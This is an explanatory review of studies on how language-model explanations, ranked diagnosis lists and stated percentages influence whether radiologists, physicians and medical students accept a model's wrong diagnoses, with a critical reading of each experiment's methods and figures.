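# How language model explanations and stated uncertainty affect whether clinicians adopt wrong diagnoses

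## What it means for a clinician to adopt a wrong diagnosis from a language model

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can return a diagnosis from a written description of a patient. The diagnosis usually comes with reasoning, a list of alternatives, references to the medical literature, or a statement of confidence. The clinician makes the final decision, and the model is sometimes wrong. Accepting its output when it is wrong is called overreliance. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to give an automated recommendation more weight than its accuracy justifies. Another is lack of knowledge, since a doctor who knows little about a disease may follow wrong advice from any source.

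Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, report that experiments on AI advice surged from about 2020. Those experiments typically used systems that returned one label from a fixed set. A language model's advice also includes the words around the answer, which may make a clinician more or less likely to accept a wrong one.

### One wrong answer in four forms

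In an invented case, a 58-year-old man with high blood pressure arrives with sudden, severe chest pain and sweating. His blood pressure is much lower in his left arm than in his right. He has an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, but the model's diagnosis is a heart attack. The mistake is dangerous because the blood thinners that doctors give for a heart attack can make a dissection worse.

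The model might return only "heart attack", or it might add an explanation, which is text supporting the answer. For example, it might say that the man's age, blood pressure, sweating and severe pain all fit a blocked coronary artery. An explanation need not describe how the model computed its answer, and this one leaves out the difference between the arms. An explanation that goes from the findings to one diagnosis through a series of steps is called a step-by-step explanation, or "chain-of-thought" in the research papers.

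The model could also present the same error in a ranked list of possible diagnoses, ordered by likelihood, with or without probabilities. Doctors call this a differential diagnosis. For example, the list might give heart attack 72%, blood clot in the lung 15%, and aortic dissection 8%. The clinician would then see the correct diagnosis, aortic dissection, in third place. Or the model might use hedged wording, such as "I'm not sure, but this looks most like a heart attack."

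The 72% is a stated confidence, a number, grade or colour showing how likely the answer is to be right. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. If a model is perfectly calibrated, its answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and researchers often measure it by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that gave every answer 70% confidence and was right 70% of the time would have perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its percentages would not help anyone find the wrong answers.

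### Checking the answer or being persuaded by it

There is good reason to expect an explanation to help. A doctor who reads the rationale above may notice that it ignores the arm pressures, which she couldn't tell from the answer alone. There is equally good reason to expect harm, because a fluent explanation seems competent and may persuade her to accept an answer whether it is right or wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore predicted that explanations would affect people's resistance to wrong advice, but did not predict the direction of the effect.

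Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, offered a way to reconcile the two. They argued that an explanation helps only as far as it lets a person verify the answer, and otherwise tends to raise trust whether or not the AI is right. For example, someone told only that a maze has a way out has to solve the maze to check, but can check a highlighted path in moments. They reviewed 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 others, including one on sepsis treatment, people with the AI did not outperform both. In the remaining three, the AI's answer and confidence score produced the same benefit without an explanation. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the studies were published, so their review illustrates their idea more than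 it tests it.

Diagnosis is probably near the middle of their scale. A doctor can check the chart in seconds to see whether the patient has a finding that the explanation mentions. But judging whether the sweating and the severity of the pain outweigh a difference between the arms takes much the same knowledge as making the diagnosis. So explanations probably help doctors spot invented findings fairly well, but don't help them much when the model has weighed real findings badly.

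Experiments with text explanations give some support to the pessimistic view. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier work in which people believed long, plausible explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the effect of explanations on people's tendency to follow advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. In one comparison, participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations did little measurable harm in that study, but they did not help people spot the errors either.

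Results from clinicians are mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of these, the explanations or confidence scores improved interpretability and diagnostic accuracy. In an overlapping group of 22, format mattered, and some styles added mental load or led to overreliance. Many of the helpful explanations were heatmaps on medical images or comparisons with similar cases, which are very different from a paragraph of argument.

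*AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on language models as sources of second opinions, summarises two results closer to the question. Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy and that visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations from a language model raised physicians' agreement with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors. Higher agreement is only desirable when the diagnoses are right, so the meaning of such a result depends on whether the study counts agreement with all diagnoses or only with wrong ones.

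### Three ways to measure adoption

In an invented example, a clinician diagnoses 100 written patient cases (vignettes). For each one, she records a first answer, reads the model's output and then records a final answer.

| Clinician's first answer | Model's answer | Cases | What the clinician does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Keeps all 60 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps 6, switches 4 to the wrong answer | 6 |
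| Wrong | Right | 25 | Switches 16 to the right answer, keeps 9 | 16 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Stays wrong in all 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | | **82** |

**Revision of a recorded first answer.** The clinician changed her mind in 20 cases, and because her first answers are on record, anyone can see that 16 of the changes were for the better and 4 for the worse. This is the most informative design, and it has become the usual one. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, examined 22 experiments that measured how well people tell good AI advice from bad, and 20 of them used a procedure with two or more steps. (Also 20 of the 22 recruited lay people or crowd workers, which is why their findings may not carry over to doctors.)

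A study design that collects a clinician's own diagnosis before showing the model's may understate how often clinicians adopt errors from real tools, some of which display their output immediately. Fok and Weld note that an explanation can anchor people who see it before forming their own view, and a clinician who has already committed to an answer has some protection against this.

**Agreement with a wrong output.** Many studies measure adherence, the share of cases in which the clinician's final diagnosis matches the model's, whether or not the model caused the match. Researchers then look at adherence in the cases where the model was wrong. In the example, the model is wrong 15 times. If the clinician's own wrong answer was the same as the model's in all five cases of the fourth row, she agrees with 9 of the 15 wrong outputs, or 60%. But the model changed her answer in only four of those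 nine cases, and she would have given the same wrong diagnosis without it in the other five.

Agreeing with wrong advice therefore does not by itself show that the advice caused the error. Schemmer and colleagues also see an ethical difference between a person who gives up a right answer because of an AI's advice and one who could not have solved the case anyway. They use "over-reliance" only for the first case.

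**Accuracy against a control group.** A study can also give some clinicians the wrong outputs and let others work on the same cases without any. The clinician in the example gets 10 of the 15 cases right (67%) working alone and 6 (40%) with the model's wrong outputs. In a trial with comparable groups, a drop of that size would be good evidence that the wrong advice did harm, even if nobody wrote down a first answer. But the comparison cannot identify the cases in which someone gave up a right diagnosis, and it shows only the net effect of gains and losses. This matters particularly for ranked lists, because a wrong list with the right diagnosis in third place will mislead some readers and remind others of something they had overlooked.

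All of these methods assume that an output is either right or wrong and that it arrives at one identifiable moment. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models fit both assumptions poorly. A person can accept the model's argument but reject its recommendation, or the reverse, and in a long conversation the model's influence builds up over many turns. Researchers who test a ranked list have to decide whether it counts as wrong when the right diagnosis is in third place, and the rate of overreliance will partly depend on that choice.

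### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that use only the cases where following the model would change whether the answer is right. Among cases where the clinician was wrong at first and the model was right, relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share in which she switched to the model's answer. Among cases where she was right at first and the model was wrong, relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which she kept her answer.

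RAIR = switches to the model's right answer ÷ cases first wrong with the model right = 16 ÷ 25 = 64%

RSR = right answers kept ÷ cases first right with the model wrong = 6 ÷ 10 = 60%

Both measures run from 0 to 100%, and a clinician who always knew when to follow the model's advice would score 100% on each. Schemmer and colleagues regard that as a theoretical goal, because some of a model's errors follow no pattern that a person could detect.

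The clinician's accuracy rises from 70% to 82%, which is a success for most patients, but four who would have had the right diagnosis now have a wrong one. She would have scored 85% by copying the model every time, so she and the model together do not meet the stricter test set by Schemmer and colleagues, which is to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone.

Suppose next that adding a persuasive explanation to every output raises RAIR to 80% and lowers RSR to 40%. Accuracy rises again, to 84%, but the clinician now loses six right diagnoses instead of four. A study that reported only accuracy would make the explanation look like an improvement. The result also depends heavily on how good the model is. If the model were right in 10 of the cases that the clinician first got wrong, and wrong in 25 of those she first got right, the original RAIR and RSR would lower her accuracy from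 70% to about 66%.

The two measures do change separately in practice. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people from an online panel to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones with an AI's help. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, a result of borderline statistical significance, but RSR changed little (71.9% without highlights and 69.5% with them). *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a trade-off. Explanations that included examples produced higher RAIR than those that only pointed to features, but lower RSR than no explanation at all, though the plausible range for the loss was wide, from 1.0% to 24.6%. Neither study involved diagnosis by a language model, but Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) have since applied both measures to physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but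 lead to false reliance* and found values near 64% for each.

RSR has two practical drawbacks. Only 10 of the 100 cases in the example count towards it, so one decision changes it by ten percentage points, and real studies with good models also have few cases that count. It also leaves out cases where a clinician starts with one wrong diagnosis and switches to a different wrong one from the model. The switch does not change her accuracy, but it may lead to a more harmful treatment for her patient.

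### Physicians and wrong advice before language models

Doctors had difficulty with wrong advice before chatbots existed. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who had less training in reading such images. Each case came with a short history, a set of findings and a suggested diagnosis. Every participant received accurate advice in six cases and inaccurate advice in two. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers attributed it to an AI system called CHEST-AI in half of the experiment and to an experienced radiologist in the other half.

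Labeling the advice as coming from an AI or a human made no significant difference to diagnostic accuracy among radiologists or other physicians. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but followed it about as often. This is a good reason to distrust studies that only ask clinicians how much they trust a tool. Radiologists performed 40.1% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians performed 37.5% better. When given inaccurate advice in two cases, 27.5% of the radiologists and 41.7% of the other physicians gave the wrong diagnosis both times. Another 28.3% of the radiologists and 17.3% of the other physicians rejected the wrong advice both times.

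These figures show that physicians agreed with wrong advice, but they are weaker evidence that the advice caused the errors. The researchers did not record physicians' answers before they saw the advice or include a group that worked without it. The 40% gap therefore combines the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of correct advice, and some physicians would have missed the harder cases unaided. The scoring can also undercount errors, because Gaube and colleagues counted any disagreement with a wrong suggestion as a correct diagnosis, even if the physician's alternative was wrong too. Finally, the wrong advice always came with plausible findings chosen to support it, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the diagnosis from the effect of the reasons given for it.

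## Radiologists shown a single answer, a ranked list or step-by-step reasoning

Researchers can give doctors the same cases and vary the form of the advice to separate the effect of a wrong diagnosis from the effect of the reasons given for it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) did this with 101 radiologists in the United States in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Radiologists who read step-by-step explanations made the most accurate diagnoses, and those who read ranked lists agreed with wrong answers far more often than the others. The paper concludes that visible reasoning helps doctors catch a model's errors. The results only partly support that conclusion, because the model made different errors in each format.

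### The experiment

The radiologists averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients online, from a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images. The cases came from the Image Challenge, a multiple-choice quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but the radiologists typed their diagnoses in their own words. Spitzer and colleagues counted only fully correct answers as right. Three radiologists on the research team had rated the difficulty of possible cases beforehand, and the team left out the very easy and very hard ones.

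An early 2024 version of GPT-4, now several generations old, wrote the advice from the same text and images. The researchers left its mistakes in. They randomly assigned each radiologist to work without the model or to see one type of output:

- **Single answer.** The prompt was "Diagnose the patient." The outputs averaged 63 words.
- **Ranked list.** GPT-4 listed five diagnoses, starting with the most likely, and explained them. The outputs averaged 209 words.
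- **Step-by-step explanation.** GPT-4 gave one diagnosis and explained it step by step. The outputs averaged 189 words.

An example that Spitzer and colleagues print in full shows how much the outputs differed. A 59-year-old woman had pain and inflammation in an eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and many more in her liver. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye. The single answer was metastatic cancer, probably from the right eye and possibly from a melanoma there. The step-by-step output began with "metastatic ocular melanoma" and then went through the findings that supported it. The ranked list of five conditions put metastatic carcinoma first and did not include melanoma.

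The single answer in the example included some explanation, although the paper's abstract describes it as an answer without one. The example also shows that a step-by-step explanation can start from its conclusion and then justify it. Most importantly, changing the prompt changed the diagnosis as well as the words around it.

| Group | Radiologists | Cases in which the model was right | Accuracy compared with no model, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
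|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 24 | n/a | n/a |
| Single answer | 24 | 15 of 20 | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Ranked list | 30 | 13 of 20 (first item), 16 of 20 (any item) | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step explanation | 23 | 16 of 20 | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Only the step-by-step group clearly did better than the radiologists working alone. The confidence intervals for the other two groups included zero, so chance could easily account for their differences. The step-by-step group also outperformed the single-answer group by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2) and the ranked-list group by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3). All three groups that received advice rated it about equally helpful.

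### Agreement with right and wrong answers

Spitzer and colleagues then measured adherence to the model's diagnoses. For the ranked list, they report using the first item as the model's diagnosis. They also judged whether each explanation was right, separately from the diagnosis.

| Format | Diagnosis right, explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong |
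|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 90.8% | 94.0% | no such cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw a ranked list agreed with wrong diagnoses at least twice as often as those in the other two groups. They also agreed with right diagnoses somewhat less often, so a greater tendency to agree with the model would not explain the pattern.

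In this sample, showing radiologists a step-by-step explanation instead of a single answer made almost no difference to how often they agreed with the model's wrong diagnosis. They gave that diagnosis 34 times out of 120 (28%) with a single answer and 28 times out of 92 (30%) with a step-by-step explanation. These counts are calculated from the percentages and the number of answers per case, which was 24 in the single-answer group and 23 in the step-by-step group.

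The step-by-step group was more accurate than the single-answer group because the model was correct in one more case and radiologists accepted its correct answers slightly more often. They accepted 340 of 368 correct step-by-step answers (92%) and 320 of 360 correct single answers (89%). These accepted answers made up 73.9% of the step-by-step group's responses and 66.7% of the single-answer group's. That 7.2-point difference is the step-by-step group's entire lead in accuracy.

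LMU Munich's *Medical diagnoses* (2026), a press release about the experiment, reports that step-by-step explanations made physicians more likely to recognise errors. This is true compared with the ranked list, but not with the single answer. In the release, Stefan Feuerriegel, one of the researchers, advises people in general to ask AI systems to explain their reasoning as well as give an answer. The paper is more cautious and calls the experiment a proof of concept.

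The step-by-step group rejected the model's wrong diagnosis 64 times, but in most of those cases the radiologist replaced it with another wrong one. Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so the step-by-step group must have scored below 80%. The group gave 340 right answers when the model was right, so fewer than 28 of the 64 rejections can have led to a correct diagnosis.

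### Why reasoning might help and a list might mislead

Spitzer and colleagues offer two explanations for their results. One is that doctors who see the model's reasoning can check it against what they know. A radiologist who reads that a lesion's shape suggests a tumour can look at the image and disagree. Fok and Weld similarly argue that explanations help when people can use them to verify an AI's answer.

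If radiologists were checking the reasoning closely, though, mistakes in it should have made them less willing to accept the diagnosis. The step-by-step format was meant to encourage checking, but radiologists in that group accepted 94.0% of right diagnoses when the explanation was wrong and 90.8% when it was right. In the other two groups, where the text was supposed to be harder to check, adherence was lower when the explanation contained mistakes. These percentages come from different cases, some probably easier than others, and a radiologist who recognises a disease may not care that the model has described it badly. Radiologists in the step-by-step group may therefore have checked the reasoning, but there is no sign of it in these results.

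Spitzer and colleagues' other explanation is that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so a doctor may choose among them and stop thinking about diseases that are not listed. They draw on *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), a psychology study of the diagrams engineers use to organise the ways a system can fail. The study used a tree for a car that fails to start, with branches for different types of cause. When the researchers left branches out, people hardly noticed.

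If a fault tree loses some of its branches, the probability of those causes ought to move to a catch-all branch for "all other" problems. In a later study, *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) found that people move only part of it. They identified availability as a broad cause: people underrate possibilities that don't come easily to mind. Unclear boundaries between the branches sometimes added to the error. The availability explanation also fits diagnosis, since doctors have to think unprompted of any disease missing from the list.

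The analogy is plausible, but there are three problems with relying on it here. First, Spitzer and colleagues did not measure whether radiologists considered diseases outside the list. Second, an illusion of completeness would explain why a doctor chooses one of the five diagnoses, but not why she chooses the first. High adherence to the first item seems to need some additional explanation, such as trust in the model's ranking. Third, the paper claims that the illusion gets stronger as a list gets longer, whereas Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail to a tree had only small effects. (Adding detail is not quite the same as adding branches, so the two claims may be compatible.)

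The paper is also inconsistent about what the list contained. According to its results section, each diagnosis came with a short justification, but according to its discussion, a weakness of the list was that it presented options "without providing explicit reasoning for each". The printed example supports the first description. Its entry for orbital pseudotumor, an inflammation behind the eye, includes the point that the condition would explain the pain but not the liver masses. The experiment therefore compared one diagnosis and a long argument with five diagnoses and a short argument for each, so it cannot show whether the number of diagnoses or the depth of the reasoning made the difference.

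The list also gave no percentages, so radiologists could see which diagnosis the model ranked first, but not whether it was far ahead of the second or almost tied with it. A list with probabilities might have a different effect, which other researchers have tested with medical students.

### Different formats came with different errors

The most serious problem is that the groups saw different wrong answers. GPT-4's single answer was wrong in five cases, the answer it gave with a step-by-step explanation in four, and the first item on its ranked list in seven. If the list's errors happened to be more convincing, radiologists would have agreed with them more often even if the format had no effect.

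The woman with melanoma shows how this could happen. "Metastatic carcinoma" is a broad diagnosis that a radiologist might well write down after seeing cancer in several organs, with or without a model. Spitzer and colleagues would then count that radiologist as following wrong advice. They didn't record radiologists' initial diagnoses, which would have revealed such cases. The control group could provide a baseline, because it diagnosed the same patients without the model. If 60% of the radiologists working alone gave the same wrong diagnosis as the list, then adherence of 63.3% would be no cause for alarm. If only 10% did, the list probably did considerable harm. The data are public, so anyone could make this comparison.

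It is also unclear how many cases the list's figures are based on. The first item was right in 13 cases, but with 30 radiologists, no division of 13 cases produces both 87.7% and 75.0%. Dividing 16 cases does, and 16 lists had the right diagnosis in any position. The figures of 63.3% and 80.0% may therefore come from only the four cases in which all five diagnoses were wrong. This matters because the fault-tree argument gives reason to expect a list to mislead doctors mainly when the right diagnosis is missing, and not when it is in second place, as it was in three of the 20 cases. Comparing those three cases with the four in which it was missing would be a useful, if very small, test of the argument.

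The model's accuracy varied with the format, and Spitzer and colleagues tried to account for this in two ways. One was to keep only the cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were both right in every format or both wrong in every format. In these cases, the radiologists' accuracy was 77.6% without the model, 89.6% with the single answer, 95.8% with the ranked list and 94.0% with the step-by-step explanation. The step-by-step group no longer had a significant advantage, and the list group scored highest.

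This result is less damaging than it looks. The percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases, and the scores are so high that the model was probably right in all or nearly all of them. The comparison suggests that radiologists can use any of the formats well when the model is right, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the model is wrong. Spitzer and colleagues add that the restriction removes the cases in which the model's support mattered most.

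They also ran a regression that kept all the cases and adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right. After adjustment, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.7 times as high with a step-by-step explanation as with a single answer, and about 2.8 times as high as with a ranked list. This is the best evidence in the paper that the format itself mattered. But the adjustment treats all wrong diagnoses alike, although an obvious mistake is much easier to reject than a subtle one.

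A third analysis adjusted for the time that radiologists took and for the length of the model's output and of their own answers. The step-by-step group was then 4.6 points more accurate than the control group, and the ranked-list group was 4.8 points less accurate. Both differences were statistically significant. However, the formats differ partly in length, and the control group had no output, so the adjustment removes some of the effect that the analysis is supposed to measure. The result therefore doesn't prove that lists reduce accuracy.

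The study also has some smaller weaknesses. Of the 156 people who agreed to take part, 42 did not finish, 11 failed an attention check and two were duplicate entries. The final groups had 23 to 30 people each, and they may not have been fully comparable if radiologists were more likely to drop out of some groups than others. The journal version dates the experiment to November and December 2025, but a preprint, *The Effect of Medical Explanations From Large Language Models on Diagnostic Decisions* (2025), had already reported the same number of answers and the same main results in March 2025. The journal's date is presumably a mistake, and it does not affect the findings.

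The experiment gives reasonable evidence that radiologists did better with GPT-4's step-by-step outputs than with its ranked lists, but much weaker evidence that a ranked list causes doctors to adopt wrong diagnoses. A cleaner experiment would show every group the same wrong diagnosis and change only the presentation.

### Other clinicians given ranked lists

In an earlier experiment, lists looked considerably safer. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, tested AMIE, a Google language model for diagnostic reasoning, with 20 American specialists in internal medicine on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two doctors read each case, and each listed three to ten possible diagnoses without help. One then revised their list using internet search and other standard resources. The other could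 use these too, but also had AMIE, which suggested ten diagnoses and answered follow-up questions.

Because the doctors recorded their first lists, McDuff and colleagues could count how often they later added or dropped the correct diagnosis. With AMIE, doctors added it in 73 cases and dropped it in 11. With search, they added it in 37 cases and dropped it in 12. The AMIE group started from a lower level, so it had more room to improve, but the number of losses was almost the same. On this measure, the language model's list was no more likely than search to make doctors discard a correct diagnosis.

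However, this measure does not penalize doctors for adding the model's wrong suggestions to their lists, as long as the right diagnosis stays on them. Doctors' lists grew from an average of 6.4 diagnoses to 7.6 with AMIE, compared with 6.9 after search. Doctors usually treat the diagnosis at the top of the list, where AMIE offered almost no advantage over search. They put the right diagnosis first in 25.2% of cases with AMIE and 24.3% with search, up from 15.9% without help. AMIE's own list lacked the right diagnosis in about 41% of cases, and the counts of gains and losses do not separate those cases from the rest.

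Spitzer and colleagues cite this experiment as one in which doctors did worse with a model's list than the model did alone. The right diagnosis was on 51.8% of the doctors' final lists and 59.1% of AMIE's. This is a sign that the doctors relied on AMIE too little, since they would have scored higher by copying its list. In interviews, some doctors told McDuff and colleagues that they had tended to stick to their original diagnoses. Writing down an answer first may therefore have made them slower to accept the model's suggestions, good or bad.

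The findings of the two experiments are therefore compatible. A list can remind a doctor of diseases she had not considered, which makes her more likely to consider the right one. It can also make her more likely to choose its first item when she has to commit to one diagnosis. McDuff and colleagues mostly measured the benefit, while Spitzer and colleagues were better able to detect the harm.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing whether step-by-step reasoning can correct a bad list. They asked 28 physicians at a hospital in Chengdu, China, to each diagnose five patients with rare blood diseases from real admission records. The physicians gave a diagnosis, answered again after seeing ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1 model, then gave a final answer after reading the model's reasoning.

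The physicians' scores rose significantly after they saw the list, but did not rise significantly further after they read the reasoning. The improvement was among recently trained doctors and senior doctors from other specialties. The blood specialists, who had started with high scores, did not improve significantly. When the right diagnosis was missing from the list, physicians were much less likely to improve, and showing them the reasoning did not change that. Yu and colleagues conclude that faulty output often misleads physicians.

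Their analysis does not establish this. They counted a physician as improved if the right diagnosis appeared in a later answer, and grouped together everyone whose answer stayed the same or got worse. A physician who ignored a useless list and kept her original diagnosis would therefore count the same as one who abandoned a right diagnosis because of it. The estimates are also extremely imprecise. The odds of not improving were about 46 times as high after a bad list as after a good one, with a confidence interval from 6 to 5,868. The experiment does suggest that adding reasoning to a list does little to help physicians find a diagnosis missing from the list. Even that is uncertain, because the physicians always saw the reasoning last, after they had already committed to an answer twice.

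Yu and colleagues also found that physicians rated the model's output lower when the list was wrong. The physicians gave these ratings after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings aren't evidence that they could recognise a bad list without being told the answer.

*Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023) found that explanations raise doctors' agreement with diagnoses, but it tested only three experienced doctors, so the finding is only suggestive. Between 5% and 30% of the language model's outputs contained possible errors. The doctors judged diagnoses that other doctors or a computer model had assigned from patients' complaints, whereas the radiologists had to make their own. It is easier to be persuaded that somebody else's diagnosis is reasonable, and a language model asked to connect symptoms to a disease will usually find a connection.

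## Medical students shown explanations with and without probabilities

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested whether percentages, which the radiologists' ranked lists lacked, make people more careful. They gave 257 medical students in China advice from a language model, with or without an explanation and with or without percentages. Explanations drew students towards the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, and adding percentages did not prevent this. The researchers also conclude that percentages make wrong explanations more harmful, but their data do not establish this.

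This study is only indirect evidence about clinicians' diagnoses. The participants were students choosing drugs, although the paper calls them physicians and refers to diagnosis. Each question described a patient and asked which of five drugs to prescribe, so a student could diagnose the patient correctly and still choose the wrong drug.

### The experiment

The students were in their fourth to sixth years at a medical school affiliated with Zhongnan Hospital in Wuhan. They first answered ten questions without help and got 61.7% right on average. Khanna and colleagues then randomly assigned 64 or 65 students to each of four groups, which received different kinds of advice on 15 further questions. All the questions came from a bank of 817 used in Chinese medical courses and licensing exams. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 73.4% of the bank correctly.

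One question was about a 68-year-old man with a past heart attack, slightly raised cholesterol and very high triglycerides, another type of fat in the blood. Students had to choose a drug to lower his blood fats. The advice with percentages was 70% atorvastatin and 30% fenofibrate, and the simpler format named one drug. The explanation went through his test results and recommended atorvastatin first because it protects patients with heart disease, with fenofibrate as a possible next step if his triglycerides stayed high.

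For each question, students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs, predicted how much more certain the advice would make them, then read it and divided the points again. The payment rule rewarded honesty by paying 2 yuan for each set of percentages, minus the sum of the squared differences between those percentages and the truth (100% for the right drug and 0% for the others). Students earned 2 yuan for putting all their points on the right drug, nothing for putting them all on a wrong one, and 1.20 yuan for dividing them evenly.

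In this experiment, a student's accuracy is the probability she assigned to the right drug. A student who assigned 70% to the right drug and 30% to another would have an accuracy of 70%, even though she would prescribe correctly.

The paper's counts come to exactly 11 questions with right advice and four with wrong advice per student, so all the students probably answered the same 15 questions. This avoids the main problem with the radiologist experiment, in which each format came with different errors. But it also means every result about wrong advice depends on about four questions. The statistical tests account for differences between students but not between questions, so they cannot show whether four other errors would have had the same effect.

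### Explanations strengthened right and wrong advice

The table gives the average probability that students put on the right drug after reading the advice.

| Advice | Model right | Model wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drug | 89.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| One drug, with explanation | 95.6% | 7.3% | 72.1% |
| Two drugs with percentages | 85.7% | 18.2% | 67.7% |
| Two drugs with percentages, with explanation | 91.7% | 11.6% | 70.4% |

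With the two formats combined, explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the model was right (from 87.4% to 93.7%) and lowered it by 4.9 points when the model was wrong (from 14.3% to 9.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the loss was 1.8 to 8.0 points. Khanna and colleagues also estimated the loss with a different statistical model and got 4.4 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 8.6. The harm is therefore probably real, at least for these four questions, but it could be small.

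Explanations still raised overall accuracy by 3.3 points because the model was usually right. If the sizes of the two effects didn't change, explanations would raise average accuracy for any model that was right more than about 44% of the time.

A student who always copied the model would score 100% when it was right and 0% when it was wrong. Explanations moved students towards that pattern in both formats. There is no sign that they helped students work out which advice to reject.

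The losses were largest when students had started with the right answer, which is the situation relative self-reliance (RSR) measures. After wrong advice, these students put 35.7% on the right drug if they saw no explanation and 21.3% if they saw one. Explanations helped by a similar amount when students started with a wrong answer and received right advice. Their accuracy was 74.6% without an explanation and 88.4% with one.

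About three quarters of the harm came from the wrong recommendation itself rather than the explanation. In Khanna, Wang and colleagues' *AI Transparency Paradox*, a working draft of the same paper, students who started with the right answer gave it a probability of 79.9% before they saw the wrong advice. The recommendation alone lowered that by about 44 percentage points, and adding an explanation lowered it by about 14 more.

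*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students, also found that misleading explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy. Correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. By contrast, explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% without a detectable increase in acceptance of wrong advice. The benefit and harm of explanations were nearly equal in the Wuhan experiment, but these two studies show that this is not a general rule.

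### Percentages did not clearly make explanations more harmful

Khanna and colleagues tested whether percentages would protect students from wrong explanations. Explanations of wrong advice did more harm when the advice included percentages, lowering students' performance by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 points without percentages. The researchers interpret this as explanations turning doubt into false certainty. A student who sees "70%" may doubt the advice until they read a convincing argument for it.

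This is plausible, but the 3.5-point difference between the two losses could easily be due to chance. Its standard error is about 3.2 points (calculated from the errors the paper reports for each loss). The 6.6-point loss was statistically significant and the 3.1-point loss was not, but that doesn't make the difference between them significant.

When wrong advice came without an explanation, students who saw percentages put 18.2% on the right drug, compared with 10.4% for students who saw a single recommendation. Adding an explanation lowered these figures to 11.6% and 7.3%, which are similar proportional drops (36% and 30%). The worst format for wrong advice was therefore a single recommendation with an explanation. On these numbers, keeping the percentages would help limit the damage from a model's errors.

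The percentages that protected students when the model was wrong also lowered their accuracy when it was right. Without explanations, these effects cancelled out, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly (67.7% with percentages and 68.1% without). With explanations, overall accuracy was 72.1% with the single recommendation and 70.4% with percentages, a small but statistically significant difference.

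Even the apparent protection may partly result from the scoring. The percentages came with a second suggested drug, and students got credit for whatever probability they gave the right one. Suppose a student copies a 70/30 split. Her accuracy is 70% if the first drug is right and 30% if the second is right, but she would prescribe the first drug either way. Khanna and colleagues don't report how often the second drug was right or how often students in each group ended up favouring the wrong drug, so readers can't tell whether the percentages changed any prescriptions.

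As further evidence that percentages backfire, Khanna and colleagues calculated how often students moved further towards the model's answer than its 73% accuracy justified. After wrong advice, explanations raised this share from 63.5% to 76.2% among students who saw percentages, and from 75.8% to 77.0% among those who did not. The combination of percentages and explanations was therefore no worse than explanations alone. The counts behind these figures are also inconsistent with the rest of the paper. They include 343 answers given after wrong advice, out of 960 from the group with percentages and explanations, but four wrong model answers per student would make 256.

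In the working draft, Khanna and colleagues used almost the same results to check that explanations had similar effects in both formats. None of the draft's five hypotheses predicted that percentages would reduce the harm. The later paper adds that hypothesis and reports its rejection as a main finding. The claim that percentages backfire therefore still needs to be tested in another experiment.

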